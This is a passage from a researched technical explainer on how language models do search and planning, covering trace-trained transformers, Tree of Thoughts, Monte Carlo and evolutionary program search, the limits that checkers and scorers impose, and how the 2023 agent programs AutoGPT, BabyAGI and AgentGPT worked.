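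In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built Meta's Searchformer by training transformers on runs of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. For each position it reaches, A\* adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, then continues from the position with the lowest total. The researchers turned each run into text, with one line whenever A\* discovered a position or finished with it, followed by the final plan. The tasks were mazes and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

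Models trained on these traces found optimal plans more often than larger models trained only on the plans, despite using a tenth as many training examples. On more than 90% of the test mazes, they reproduced the algorithm's trace, thousands of tokens long, without error. Transformers can therefore follow long procedures, so something else must explain why the large commercial models tested by Stechly and colleagues could not follow a short one from a prompt.

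Lehnert and colleagues then taught the model to search more briefly. They first trained it on traces from a version of A* that broke ties at random, so that the model could produce several different traces for the same puzzle. They kept the model's traces that ended in an optimal plan and were shorter than the original, and trained it on those. The resulting Searchformer solved 93.7% of unseen Sokoban puzzles optimally. It took 26.8% fewer search steps than the original A* program, a figure described as an average in the paper's introduction but as a maximum in its abstract. The result is interesting because the model improved on the search it had copied, though an ordinary program still runs A* with a tiny fraction of the computation.

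### Why it can help to train on mistakes

A clean solution to the Countdown example begins with 74 + 24 = 98, but nothing in the problem shows that this is the right first move. To predict it reliably, a model would have to solve the puzzle in a single forward pass, before writing anything. In a search trace, the model can try a first move, write down what follows and reject it later. Lehnert and colleagues built their traces from the deterministic version of A* so that each token follows from the text before it. The extra text breaks one hard prediction into many easy ones, much as writing the running parity does.

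Gandhi and colleagues give another reason to train on traces with dead ends, which is that a model can learn from them how to recover from mistakes. A model trained only on correct solutions has no such examples. Once it makes a mistake, its text no longer resembles anything in its training data, and further errors are likely to follow.

The model may also learn to make the mistakes. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Step Back to Leap Forward*. Their training examples begin with part of a correct solution, followed by a wrong step and then a marker meaning "go back". Training ignores the model's predictions for the wrong step, so the model learns to recognise such steps without learning to produce them.

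On Countdown problems with familiar targets, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, from 28.6% to 73.5%. But most of the gain depended on a program that ran the model. The program drew 32 continuations, sent some of those with the marker back one step to try again, and chose the solution to which the model gave the highest probability. Without the program, the trained model's single most likely answer was correct only 28.9% of the time. When the program drew 32 continuations but never went back, accuracy was already 70.7%, so backtracking added about three points. The marker therefore seems to have helped mainly by identifying bad attempts. Yang and colleagues then trained the model on the correct solutions the program had found, and after one round its single attempts were nearly as accurate as the full search.

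Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, combined failed searches with correct solutions. They first gave part of the answer to a model trained using Gandhi and colleagues' method. When given the correct first move, the model succeeded in 73% of its searches, and when given the first two, it succeeded in 92%. This shows that success depends heavily on a good opening guess. But the resulting texts were unlike what the model would have written by itself, and the researchers worried that training on them would damage its ability to search.

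They therefore inserted correct moves into the model's own failed searches. They found a place where the model had tried a wrong move from a correct state, replaced that move with the right one, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. If it failed again, they inserted the next correct move. The finished text contained some real dead ends before the correct moves, and it was more like the model's ordinary output. After training on such texts and then reinforcement learning, the model solved 75% of problems with familiar targets and 73% with new ones. Reinforcement learning without the guided texts reached about 65%.

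Keeping more of the failed search made the text more natural to the model but left less room to finish, since many of the longest traces were already close to the 4,096-token limit. Choosing the insertion point at random worked better than always choosing the earliest or latest one.

### One long search or many short attempts

In the *Stream of Search* comparison, the model that searched did better, but it also wrote much more text for each problem. The other model could have used the same amount of computation to make many separate attempts. Qin and colleagues tested this by training one set of small models on depth-first traces and another on just the correct solutions from those traces, then giving both the same computing budget. The first set used it for one long search, while the second used it for independent attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any of them was correct.

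The single long search did better on hard Sudoku puzzles, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in, but the many short attempts did better on Countdown at every budget. The advantage that Gandhi and colleagues found on Countdown may therefore have come largely from the extra computation, although the two papers used models of different sizes.

Qin and colleagues offer several explanations for why the model trained on search traces did worse on Countdown. One is that it imitated the depth-first program that produced the traces. It tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the program, while the model trained on solutions usually needed fewer than ten attempts. Increasing the networks from 3 million to 144 million parameters improved the model trained on solutions but not the one trained on traces. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped somewhat.

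Another explanation is that the traces were too wordy. The researchers trained another model on traces that left out one intermediate step, reasoning that the network could do that step internally. This model performed about as well as the one that made independent attempts. Long traces also take a lot of computation to produce. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the computation needed for a search grows faster than its length.

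The difference between the games probably has to do with depth. Countdown with four numbers takes three moves, while a hard Sudoku puzzle leaves 50 to 60 cells to fill. If a model had an independent 90% chance of choosing correctly at each step, it would get all three steps right in 73% of attempts but all fifty in only 0.5%. A search that backtracks can keep the steps it got right instead of starting over, as an independent attempt does.

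To test this explanation, Qin and colleagues joined two Countdown problems, so that the model had to reach one target before starting on the next. The independent attempts' lead shrank, and in some cases the long search did better. In Sudoku, filling in ten more cells narrowed the long search's lead, although the effect was clear only for the larger of two models. The evidence is fairly good for these two games, but the paper leaves mathematics and programming to future work.

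Reinforcement learning, which was also used to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, improved the backtracking model's results on Countdown at every budget. At the largest budget, the model solved nearly 70% of the test problems, against 57% for the program that had produced its training data, and it copied that program's mistakes less closely than before. The model trained on solutions became much better at finding the answer in one attempt, succeeding just over 40% of the time. But its attempts also became more alike, so additional attempts helped less than before.

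The independent attempts also had the advantage that their answers could be checked perfectly. Anyone can check a Countdown solution by doing the arithmetic, so one correct attempt among many was enough. When Qin and colleagues took the most common answer instead, accuracy fell to about that of a single attempt, partly because Countdown puzzles often have several correct solutions that split the vote. Many real tasks have no easy and reliable check, which makes it much harder to benefit from a correct attempt among wrong ones.

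## Searches run by a program that calls the model

Ordinary code can keep track of a search, which a model has to do itself when it searches within a single text. The program stores the partial solutions, decides which to extend next, and calls the model only to suggest steps and, in many designs, to score the results.

### Tree of Thoughts as an algorithm

*Tree of Thoughts* treats a problem as a tree of partial solutions. The developer first chooses the size of each step, such as one equation in the Game of 24 or one word in a crossword. The paper recommends steps small enough for the model to produce varied candidates and large enough for it to judge whether each one is likely to lead to a solution.

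For the Game of 24, the program searches breadth-first. It begins with a list that holds only the four starting numbers, then goes through this cycle three times:

1. For every state on the list, the model proposes next steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. The model rates each new state "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", depending on whether the remaining numbers can make 24. The program collects three ratings per state and combines them into a score.
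3. The program keeps the five states with the highest scores and discards the rest.

After the third cycle, the model writes the best path as a single equation. To rate a state, the model tries a few quick combinations, such as adding 5, 5 and 14 to get 24. It also uses common sense to rule out states such as 1, 2 and 3, which are too small to reach 24. The program never returns to a state it has discarded, so it relies on keeping several alternatives.

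The researchers tested this with GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games.

| Method | Games solved | Tokens written per game | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% | | |
| 100 direct answers, any correct | 33% | 1,800 | $0.13 |
| 100 chains of thought, any correct | 49% | 6,700 | $0.47 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one state | 45% | | |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five states | 74% | 5,500 | $0.74 |

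The famous jump from 4% to 74% compares one short attempt with a tree search that writes about as much text as 100 attempts. A better baseline is the 49% of games solved by at least one of 100 separate attempts. That figure favours the separate attempts, because it assumes that someone picks out the correct one every time. The tree search still solved about one and a half times as many games, and cost about 1.6 times as much.

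Tree of Thoughts also needs many calls to the model. The list holds one state in the first cycle and up to five in each of the other two, which makes 11 calls for proposals. If each call produces nine new states, the model has to rate 99 states, for a total of 110 calls when the three ratings of a state count as one. Sel and colleagues measured an average of 109.1 calls when they ran the method, which solved 69% of the games. Their own method, which writes out the search in one text, solved 71% with a single call. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports that a tree search using fewer tokens, about 15,300 per game, solved 81%. Sel and colleagues counted about 19,400 for Tree of Thoughts, including the prompts, though the two papers may not have used the same model.

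For small crosswords, the program searches depth-first instead. It fills in the most promising word, asks the model whether each remaining clue can still be answered, and backtracks if any looks impossible. This solved 4 of the 20 puzzles and got 60% of the words right, compared with 15.6% for a chain of thought and 20% for the same search without backtracking.

The crosswords also show that a search can miss correct solutions when the model judges them badly. GPT-4 classed the rare word "agend" as a misspelling, so it could reject a correct grid. When the researchers stopped the program from abandoning branches that GPT-4 judged impossible, it reached the right solution to three puzzles it had otherwise missed. But abandoning branches still gave better results overall, because without it the program failed to identify most of its correct solutions and the share of correct words fell to 41.5%.

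In the Game of 24, proposing good steps mattered more than judging them. GPT-3.5 solved 19% of the games when it both proposed and judged the steps. The success rate rose to 31% when GPT-4 judged the steps that GPT-3.5 proposed, and to 64% when GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 judged them.

### Monte Carlo variants

A half-finished solution is hard to judge, so some programs finish it first. *Monte Carlo tree search* picks a promising state, adds a step, continues from there to some outcome, and updates the score of every state along the way. Over many rounds, it explores the branches with good outcomes more often.

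*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) introduced a version called RAP, in which the model also predicts what state each action would lead to. This lets the program look several steps ahead without acting in the real world. A trip planner built this way could predict that the flight to Munich arrives after the last train has left. But if a prediction is wrong, the search builds on that mistake.

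*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) introduces LATS, which replaces the predictions with real feedback. The program carries out each action, such as looking up the timetable, and adds the result to the tree. The model still proposes the actions and scores the attempts. This suits tasks where an agent can easily start again, such as looking things up or running code. It is less suitable for buying tickets, because the program would have to pay for every branch it explored.

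Using a program to run the search doesn't always help. *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024) compared several methods on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using a small Llama 3 model.

| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 170 | 76.9% |
| Most common answer from 32 chains | 5,200 | 87.3% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 10,800 | 83.0% |
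| RAP | 18,600 | 86.2% |
| SWAP, the paper's own method | 12,400 | 92.6% |

A simple vote beat both Tree of Thoughts and RAP at half the cost or less. SWAP beat the vote, but it relies on a model with extra training for the task. School word problems also rarely require backtracking, so tree search has little chance to help.

### Why the checker sets the limit

The simplest search is repeated sampling, in which a program chooses among many independent attempts. According to *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), this method needs both *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, and *precision*, how often the program can pick out a correct attempt.

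Coverage is the easy part. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that all 50 attempts fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so at least one is correct about 92% of the time.

Now suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts the 50 right answers and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 50 of the 145 accepted answers, or about 34%, are right, so a program that returns the first accepted answer will be wrong about two times in three. Allowing more attempts doesn't help, because the proportion of right answers among those accepted stays the same.

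The harder the problem, the better the checker has to be:

| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Share of accepted answers that are right, if 5% of attempts succeed | The same, if 1% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 9% |
| 1% | 84% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 91% |

Brown and colleagues found the same gap in practice. On 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style questions, a small Llama 3 model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. But when the program had to choose an answer by majority vote or with a trained scorer, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Some of the coverage is probably luck, since an attempt counts as correct if its final answer matches. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that was right 0.27% of the time, reached 57% coverage with 10,000 attempts.

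Extra attempts helped much more when an automatic test could check them. SWE-bench Lite consists of real bug reports from software projects, and a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt and 56% in 250 attempts, while the best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt. Five attempts with DeepSeek's model fixed more bugs than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at under a third of the price. However, these results depend on using the same tests to choose a fix and to grade it, and a programmer with a new bug may have no test that catches it.

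Software tests can also miss errors. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models retry programming tasks until their code passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran much more thorough tests on that code. Weaker models were more likely to write code that passed the ordinary tests but failed the thorough ones. Many of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

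Making more attempts can also make the results worse. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on a hard problem the first solution to pass the check is more likely to be wrong. When the researchers included a penalty for delivering faulty code, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if the computing was free. It was sometimes zero when the model was weak and the penalty was large.

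### How accurate a scorer has to be

A tree search uses its scorer at every step, so a wrong score early in the search can send it down the wrong branch. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how much this matters. They had CodeLlama-13B write database queries and short programs to solve word problems, and compared Monte Carlo tree search with *re-ranking*, in which the model writes several complete programs and the scorer picks one.

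To control the scorer's accuracy, the researchers based its scores on the true answers and deliberately inverted some of the scores. When accuracy was 80% or lower, tree search did worse than re-ranking. At about 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to outperform re-ranking. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than re-ranking, mostly because it repeatedly completed unfinished programs to score them. The researchers had tried scoring unfinished programs directly, but the models struggled to do this.

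They then measured how often real models scored a correct program higher than a wrong one. Guessing would get 50%. GPT-4-Turbo got about 76% on both sets of database queries and 93.8% on the word problems. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 67.0% and 64.3% on the queries.

Running the programs made the scoring much more accurate. In half of a sample of CodeLlama's errors, the model had preferred a query that could not run. When the scorer rejected such queries and GPT-3.5-Turbo was given the results of the others, its accuracy at judging queries rose to about 90%. But tree search using these scores still didn't clearly beat re-ranking. Even with perfect scores, its lead was statistically significant on only one of the three datasets.

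Chen and colleagues' threshold is rough and may not hold beyond their own method and tasks. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, *Tree of Thoughts* solved 64% of its games, perhaps because a few additions can show whether two or three numbers make 24, while it is hard to tell from half a database query whether it will work. The program also kept five states at each step, so the judge didn't have to rank the right one first.

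### Letting outside checkers decide

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues propose that models suggest plans and sound outside checkers decide whether to accept them. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong solution.

In their design, the model writes a plan and passes it to a group of critics. For the wedding trip, one critic might add up the fares and another might compare arrival and departure times. If the plan passes all the hard critics, which check correctness, the program returns it. Otherwise a controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt and the model tries again. A critic may report only that the plan failed, list everything wrong with it or suggest a repair. The model can also help people write the critics, and it can judge style, for which no exact test exists.

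Any plan this design returns is certain to be correct by the critics' rules, but the program may fail to find one, since that depends on the model's suggestions. In Blocks World, the block-stacking task, GPT-4 alone solved about 34% of 600 problems. With feedback from a standard plan checker, it solved 82% within 15 rounds. In a version with misleading names for the objects and actions, it solved only about 10% even with feedback, because it rarely suggested anything close to a working plan. On a travel-planning benchmark, GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate was 0.7% with the best earlier prompts and about 4% with the critics.

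Kambhampati and colleagues agree that classical planning software already solves Blocks World with far less computation. They argue that their design is useful for problems too loosely specified for such software, where separate critics can still each check one part of a plan.

They are sceptical of *Tree of Thoughts*. They see its tree mainly as a way to produce varied prompts, and think the Game of 24 suits the method because anyone can check a solution with simple arithmetic. They report that the models' own criticisms in this game were often wrong. They also reject the common idea that a model should find checking easier than solving. They argue that this may be true for someone who reasons through a problem, but that a model that mostly retrieves remembered text has no such advantage.

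Those who expect learned checking to be enough can answer that a search doesn't need a perfect checker. *Tree of Thoughts* had already argued that its ratings need only be "approximately helpful", since they guide the search and don't have to prove anything. Outside checkers also have limits. A program that checks plans against the timetables can approve one that has the guests changing trains at three in the morning, because nobody wrote a rule against it. For many tasks, such as judging an essay, nobody knows how to write a sound checker.

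The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Kambhampati and colleagues say in a footnote that developers could train models to check plans if they gave up the guarantee. The two sides still dispute whether learned checkers are accurate enough, which depends on the model and the task. Kambhampati and colleagues also argue more broadly that a system taking constant time per token can't be reasoning in a principled way. This argument is weaker because it applies to a single forward pass but not to a model that writes out its steps.

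There is a strong case for using a sound checker when a mistake would have serious consequences and the rules are clear. In other cases, a learned checker may be the only one available.

### Programs that evolve under a strict test

Some of the most successful searches look for a computer program, because a program can be run and scored. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, Google DeepMind's FunSearch. In this evolutionary search, a language model writes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the better ones become the starting point for new ones. The evaluator guards against the plausible but false statements that models tend to produce. The researchers report that FunSearch beat the best known results on important problems, which ordinary prompting of the model had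 not done.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works in much the same way. The user supplies a description of the goal, a simple program that may be far from optimal, and an evaluator that scores each program. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve takes programs from its database, asks language models to modify them, then compiles and scores the new versions. Only correct programs with high scores go back into the database. AlphaEvolve also keeps some variety among the programs, for example in their length and complexity, so that one early success doesn't crowd out the others.

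A program in the database can represent a mathematical object. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) used AlphaEvolve to look for new constructions in mathematics. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists practical uses, including scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system based on the same principle, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the approach doesn't depend on one company's software.

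It is hard to say how much AlphaEvolve adds to the bare model. Its successes are mostly improvements on earlier solutions, and we can't infer from them what the same model could have done in one attempt or in thousands of unguided ones. But the loop should help because, unlike a model writing one program, it gets a score for each program and can find a tiny improvement, keep it and build on it many times.

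Designing the evaluator also takes human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often realized what they had left out of the specification only after seeing early results.

### Searches with models as judges

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A program can test a proposed rule on the examples, but when several rules fit them all and give different answers for the new grid, the examples don't show which one is right.

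Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, built a system that generates up to 29 candidate solutions per puzzle, some by reasoning in text, some from images of the grids and some by writing code. If the early candidates agree, it stops to save money. Otherwise, three language models acting as judges each compare the reasoning behind all the candidates and pick the best two. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the system submits the two grids with the most points as its two permitted guesses.

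The system scored 72.9% on unpublished puzzles in ARC Prize's own test, at $38.99 per puzzle. The best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. In Land's run on the public puzzles, the judges got seven more answers right than a majority vote would have, and accounted for 13% of the total cost. This is fairly good evidence that models can recognise a correct answer even when most of the candidate answers are wrong.

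But seven answers probably account for only part of the lead over a single model. The system also combined several strong models and gave them many attempts. Land found that having the models refine earlier answers made the candidates more alike and lowered performance, which suggests variety was important. Judges also can't choose a correct answer if every candidate is wrong, as all 29 were in one puzzle where coloured particles move from the back of a spaceship to its nose.

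Google's *AI co-mathematician* (2026) searches over approaches to a mathematical problem, exploring several in parallel. It requires rounds of review before it accepts work, and it gives the model tools. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, tested it on the benchmark's hardest tier, entering the problems itself so that the developers could not see them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on, scored 19%.

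Three of the 23 were problems that no system had solved before, though this system missed two that others had solved. The paper credits the parallel branches, the reviews and the tools together. The scores don't show how much each contributed, so the gain can't be attributed to better checking alone.

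## How AgentGPT, AutoGPT and BabyAGI work

AutoGPT, BabyAGI and AgentGPT came out in the spring of 2023. The user typed in a goal, and the model wrote its own subtasks, chose how to carry them out and proposed more as it went along. In a tree search or an evolutionary search, a programmer decides in advance what counts as a step, how to score it and when to stop. These three programs left most of those decisions to the model. Their basic cycle came from ReAct, which researchers at Princeton and Google had published about half a year earlier.

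### Thought, action, observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for "reasoning and acting", has a language model alternate between the two. The model writes a *thought*, which is ordinary reasoning, and then an *action*, such as a search. A program carries out the action and adds the result, the *observation*, to the end of the text. The model reads the longer text and writes its next thought.

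Suppose the question is which of two magazines started first. The model writes that it has to look up both and searches for the first one. The program returns the opening sentences of the Wikipedia article, and the model writes down the year 1844. It then searches for the second magazine, writes down 1989, compares the years and gives its answer. The model has only three commands: one fetches the first five sentences of an article, another finds the next sentence containing a given phrase, and the third ends the task with an answer.

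At step t, the model has in front of it everything that has happened so far,

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where each o is an observation and each a an action. An ordinary agent picks its next action from a fixed set A. ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of text. A thought is an action from L. It changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation, but it becomes part of the text that the model reads at the next step.

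Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model, with one to six worked examples of the format. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct got 27.4% right, slightly less than a plain chain of thought (29.4%). On FEVER, where the model has to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct got 60.9% right, more than chain of thought (56.3%). The best result on HotpotQA, 35.1%, came from running ReAct first and, if it had not answered within seven steps, taking a majority vote among 21 chains of thought.

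The researchers also read a sample of the failures on HotpotQA. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with a plain chain of thought and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% for the plain chain of thought. In one frequent error, the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful.

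ReAct's most impressive results were in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With only one or two examples in the prompt, it beat agents trained on thousands of tasks by 34 and 10 percentage points, respectively. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the ALFWorld performance to how closely the worked examples resembled the test tasks, rather than to the alternation of thought and action or the content of the thoughts. Trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could make the method perform worse.

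One of Yao and colleagues' own results also suggests that the cycle alone is not enough. When they prompted two smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of the four methods they compared on HotpotQA, but it became the best after they trained the models on 3,000 successful runs.

### Three releases in one spring

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It soon became the top trending project on GitHub. Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI the same month. According to its documentation, he had never held a job as a developer, and the current project is meant to share ideas and start discussion.

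AgentGPT, made by Asim Shrestha, Adam Watkins and Srijan Subedi of the company Reworkd, followed in early April. According to TechTarget's *What is AgentGPT*, the main difference from AutoGPT was that AgentGPT ran on a website, while AutoGPT ran on the user's own computer. AutoGPT's users had to install the program and pay OpenAI for access to the model, but anyone with a browser could try AgentGPT. thenote.app's *After AgentGPT’s success, Reworkd pivots to web-scraping AI agents* reports that it gained more than 100,000 daily users in a week.

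None of the three original projects lasted long in its first form. Reworkd's founders decided that general agents were too broad a product and turned to agents that collect data from websites. They published AgentGPT's last version, 1.0.0, in November 2023. Voiceflow's *AgentGPT* (2026), a review by a company with a competing product, reports that Reworkd archived the code on 28 January 2026, making it read-only. Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in 2024 and reused its name for a framework in which an agent writes and stores its own functions. AutoGPT's company raised $12 million in October 2023 to continue development.

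### AgentGPT step by step

Reworkd's *Assemble, configure, and deploy autonomous AI Agent(s) in your browser*, the project's introductory page, describes an agent that thinks of tasks, carries them out and learns from the results. "Learns" here means only that results go into later prompts, since the model's weights stay the same. For the wedding trip, a run would go roughly like this:

1. The user gives the agent a name, such as WeddingGPT, and a goal, such as getting from Lisbon to Vienna by noon on Friday for under 300 euros.
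2. The model writes a list of tasks, perhaps to find flights, compare fares and look for a hotel.
3. The program takes the first task, and the model either picks a tool for it, such as web search, or answers directly.
4. The program runs the tool, and the model writes up the result.
5. The program shows the model the result and asks for any further tasks. If the cheapest flight goes to Munich, the model might add a task to find a train from there.
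6. The program moves on to the next task. It stops when the list is empty or when the run has used up its allowance.

Reworkd relied mainly on a technique called Plan and Solve to create the task list. The model gets no worked examples and has to understand the problem, pick out the relevant values (here noon, Friday and 300 euros) and then write a step-by-step plan. The documentation also lists ReAct as a technique and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 as the main models, with a warning that they are sensitive to the smallest details of a prompt.

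According to Reworkd's release notes, *Releases*, AgentGPT introduced web search as a preview in version 0.3 and turned it on by default in version 0.5, which also added tools for writing code and making images. Without search, an agent asked to find flights could only write down what the model remembered or made up about them.

Version 0.7 added a filter for repeated tasks, which suggests that the model often proposed work already on its list. The filter used a *vector store*, a database that turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. The filter can therefore recognise "research flights to Vienna" and "look up air travel from Lisbon to Vienna" as nearly the same task, though they share few words.

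In the original design, users had no good way to correct a misunderstood goal once the agent had started. Later versions helped by letting them pause and edit an agent, from version 0.9, and chat with it during a run, from version 0.9.5.

Many early runs ended because they reached a usage limit. Weights & Biases' *A Fun AutoGPT App*, a user's account from 12 April 2023, describes an agent whose goal was to win a hackathon, a programming contest. The agent split the goal into subtasks and started on them, then stopped when it reached the limit.

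### AutoGPT's prompt

AutoGPT sent the model one long prompt at every step, and the model had to write its plan afresh in each reply. There was no separate queue of tasks. A programmer on OpenAI's developer forum reconstructed this prompt, spent a night running it through GPT-4 by hand, and published the full text in a post called *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*. LangChain, a popular library for building programs around language models, has a version of AutoGPT's prompt builder with much of the same wording.

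The prompt opens with the agent's name, its role and the user's goals, followed by four constraints. The model has a short-term memory of about 4,000 words, so it should save important information to files immediately. If it is unsure how it did something before, thinking about similar events will help it remember. It gets no help from the user, and it may use only the listed commands.

The agent has twenty commands, including searching Google, reading a web page, writing and deleting files, running a Python program, posting a tweet, starting another agent and doing nothing. The last command, "task_complete", shuts the agent down. The prompt then lists the agent's resources, such as internet access and helper agents that run on GPT-3.5. It also gives the model four instructions about performance, which are to keep reviewing its actions, criticise its own "big-picture behavior", reflect on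 past decisions and finish in as few steps as possible, because every command has a cost.

The reply must be in JSON, a text format that ordinary code can split into labelled fields. In the forum programmer's run, the goal was to write a short story about flowers, and the first reply contained the following.

| Field | Content of the first reply |
|---|---|
| Text | It needs to write a short story about flowers |
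| Reasoning | The user set this task and probably wants something original and coherent |
| Plan | Research flowers and their meanings, think of ideas, choose one and outline it, draft, edit, make a cover image, tweet the story |
| Criticism | Avoid copying other stories, avoid clichés, keep it simple |
| Speak | A summary of the plan for the user |
| Command | Search Google for types of flowers and their meanings |

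This is ReAct's cycle in a stricter format. The first four fields are the thought, the command is the action, and the program adds the search results to the next prompt as the observation. In its continuous mode, AutoGPT carried out each command without asking the user.

The self-criticism sounds like the evaluation step of a search, but the model wrote it in the same reply as the plan and the command, and the program only added it to later prompts. In the published run, the criticisms were mostly sensible reminders, such as not to generate too many ideas. The plan hardly changed between replies, except that finished steps disappeared from the top. The programmer doubted that the criticism field was necessary, but found that removing the reasoning field caused problems.

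The run does include one small search. A helper agent produced story ideas, another rated them, and the main model had to choose among eight. It wrote a short Python program containing the ideas and their ratings, with a loop to find the highest. But it chose a command that sent the code to a model for evaluation instead of running it, which, as the programmer points out, amounts to asking for a guess. The code as printed could not have run anyway, because apostrophes in the story ideas end the quotations too early. After the programmer added a command for stating a choice, the model picked the only idea with the top rating, about a botanist who finds a rare orchid in the Amazon.

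The programmer also objected to the helper agents, because they could not make any decision that the main model couldn't have made itself. The helpers introduced errors too. For instance, the first helper did not receive the search results about flowers until the programmer added a field for them. AutoGPT also seemed to put each of the model's replies into the next prompt twice.

The prompt contains no example of a task carried out from start to finish. Yao and colleagues had given PaLM at least one for every kind of task. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* argues that close examples explain most of ReAct's success in ALFWorld. If that is right, AutoGPT and AgentGPT kept ReAct's cycle but left out the main reason it worked. Their developers had little choice, because nobody can write examples in advance for every goal a user might type in.

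### BabyAGI's loop

BabyAGI is the simplest of the three. It makes three calls to the model in each cycle, one to carry out a task, one to create new tasks and one to put the list in order. In LangChain's version of the program, the loop works like this:

```
tasks = ["Make a todo list"]
memory = empty vector store
repeat (until an optional limit on cycles):
    task    = take the first item from tasks
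    context = names of the 5 tasks in memory whose results best match the goal
    result  = MODEL("do this task", goal, context, task)
    save result in memory under the name of task
    new     = MODEL("create new tasks", goal, task, result, tasks)
    tasks   = MODEL("put these in order", goal, tasks + new)
```

The program saves the full result of every task in memory, but each lookup gives the model only the names of earlier tasks. If the current task were to book a hotel, the prompt could show that the agent had already looked for flights, but not when any of them arrived. The call that creates new tasks includes the latest result in full but no earlier ones. Every lookup also uses the overall goal as its query, whatever the current task, so it tends to return the same few entries.

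The third call replaces the whole task list with the model's output. The program reads one numbered task per line and ignores lines in any other form. If the model leaves out a task or its number when copying the list, that task is lost.

No step checks whether the agent has reached its goal. The loop ends only when it reaches a limit on cycles, which is off by default. An agent that found a good route to Vienna on its third cycle would keep creating and ordering tasks until someone stopped the program.

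### Which parts of a search they have

All three programs generate subtasks and choose what to do next. The other parts of a search are mostly missing or left to the model.

| | AgentGPT | AutoGPT | BabyAGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates | A task list, then more tasks after each result | A plan and one command per reply | More tasks after each result |
| Evaluates | Filters out repeated tasks, from version 0.7 | Self-criticism within the reply | The model ranks the tasks |
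| Chooses next | The next task on the list | The command in the reply | The top task after ranking |
| Stops when | Tasks or allowance run out | The model declares the task complete | It reaches the limit on cycles, if there is one |
| Tests success independently | No | No | No |
| Restores an earlier state | No | No | No |

Like the path-finding algorithm A\*, BabyAGI keeps an ordered list and continues from the most promising entry. In A\*, the entries are alternatives, and only one of them has to lead to the target, whereas BabyAGI's entries are mostly parts of one plan, such as finding a flight and booking a hotel, and the agent has to do all of them. Ranking them sets the order of the work but doesn't compare plans. The model could add "consider flying to Bratislava instead" to its list, but the program wouldn't keep the two plans separate or score them against each other.

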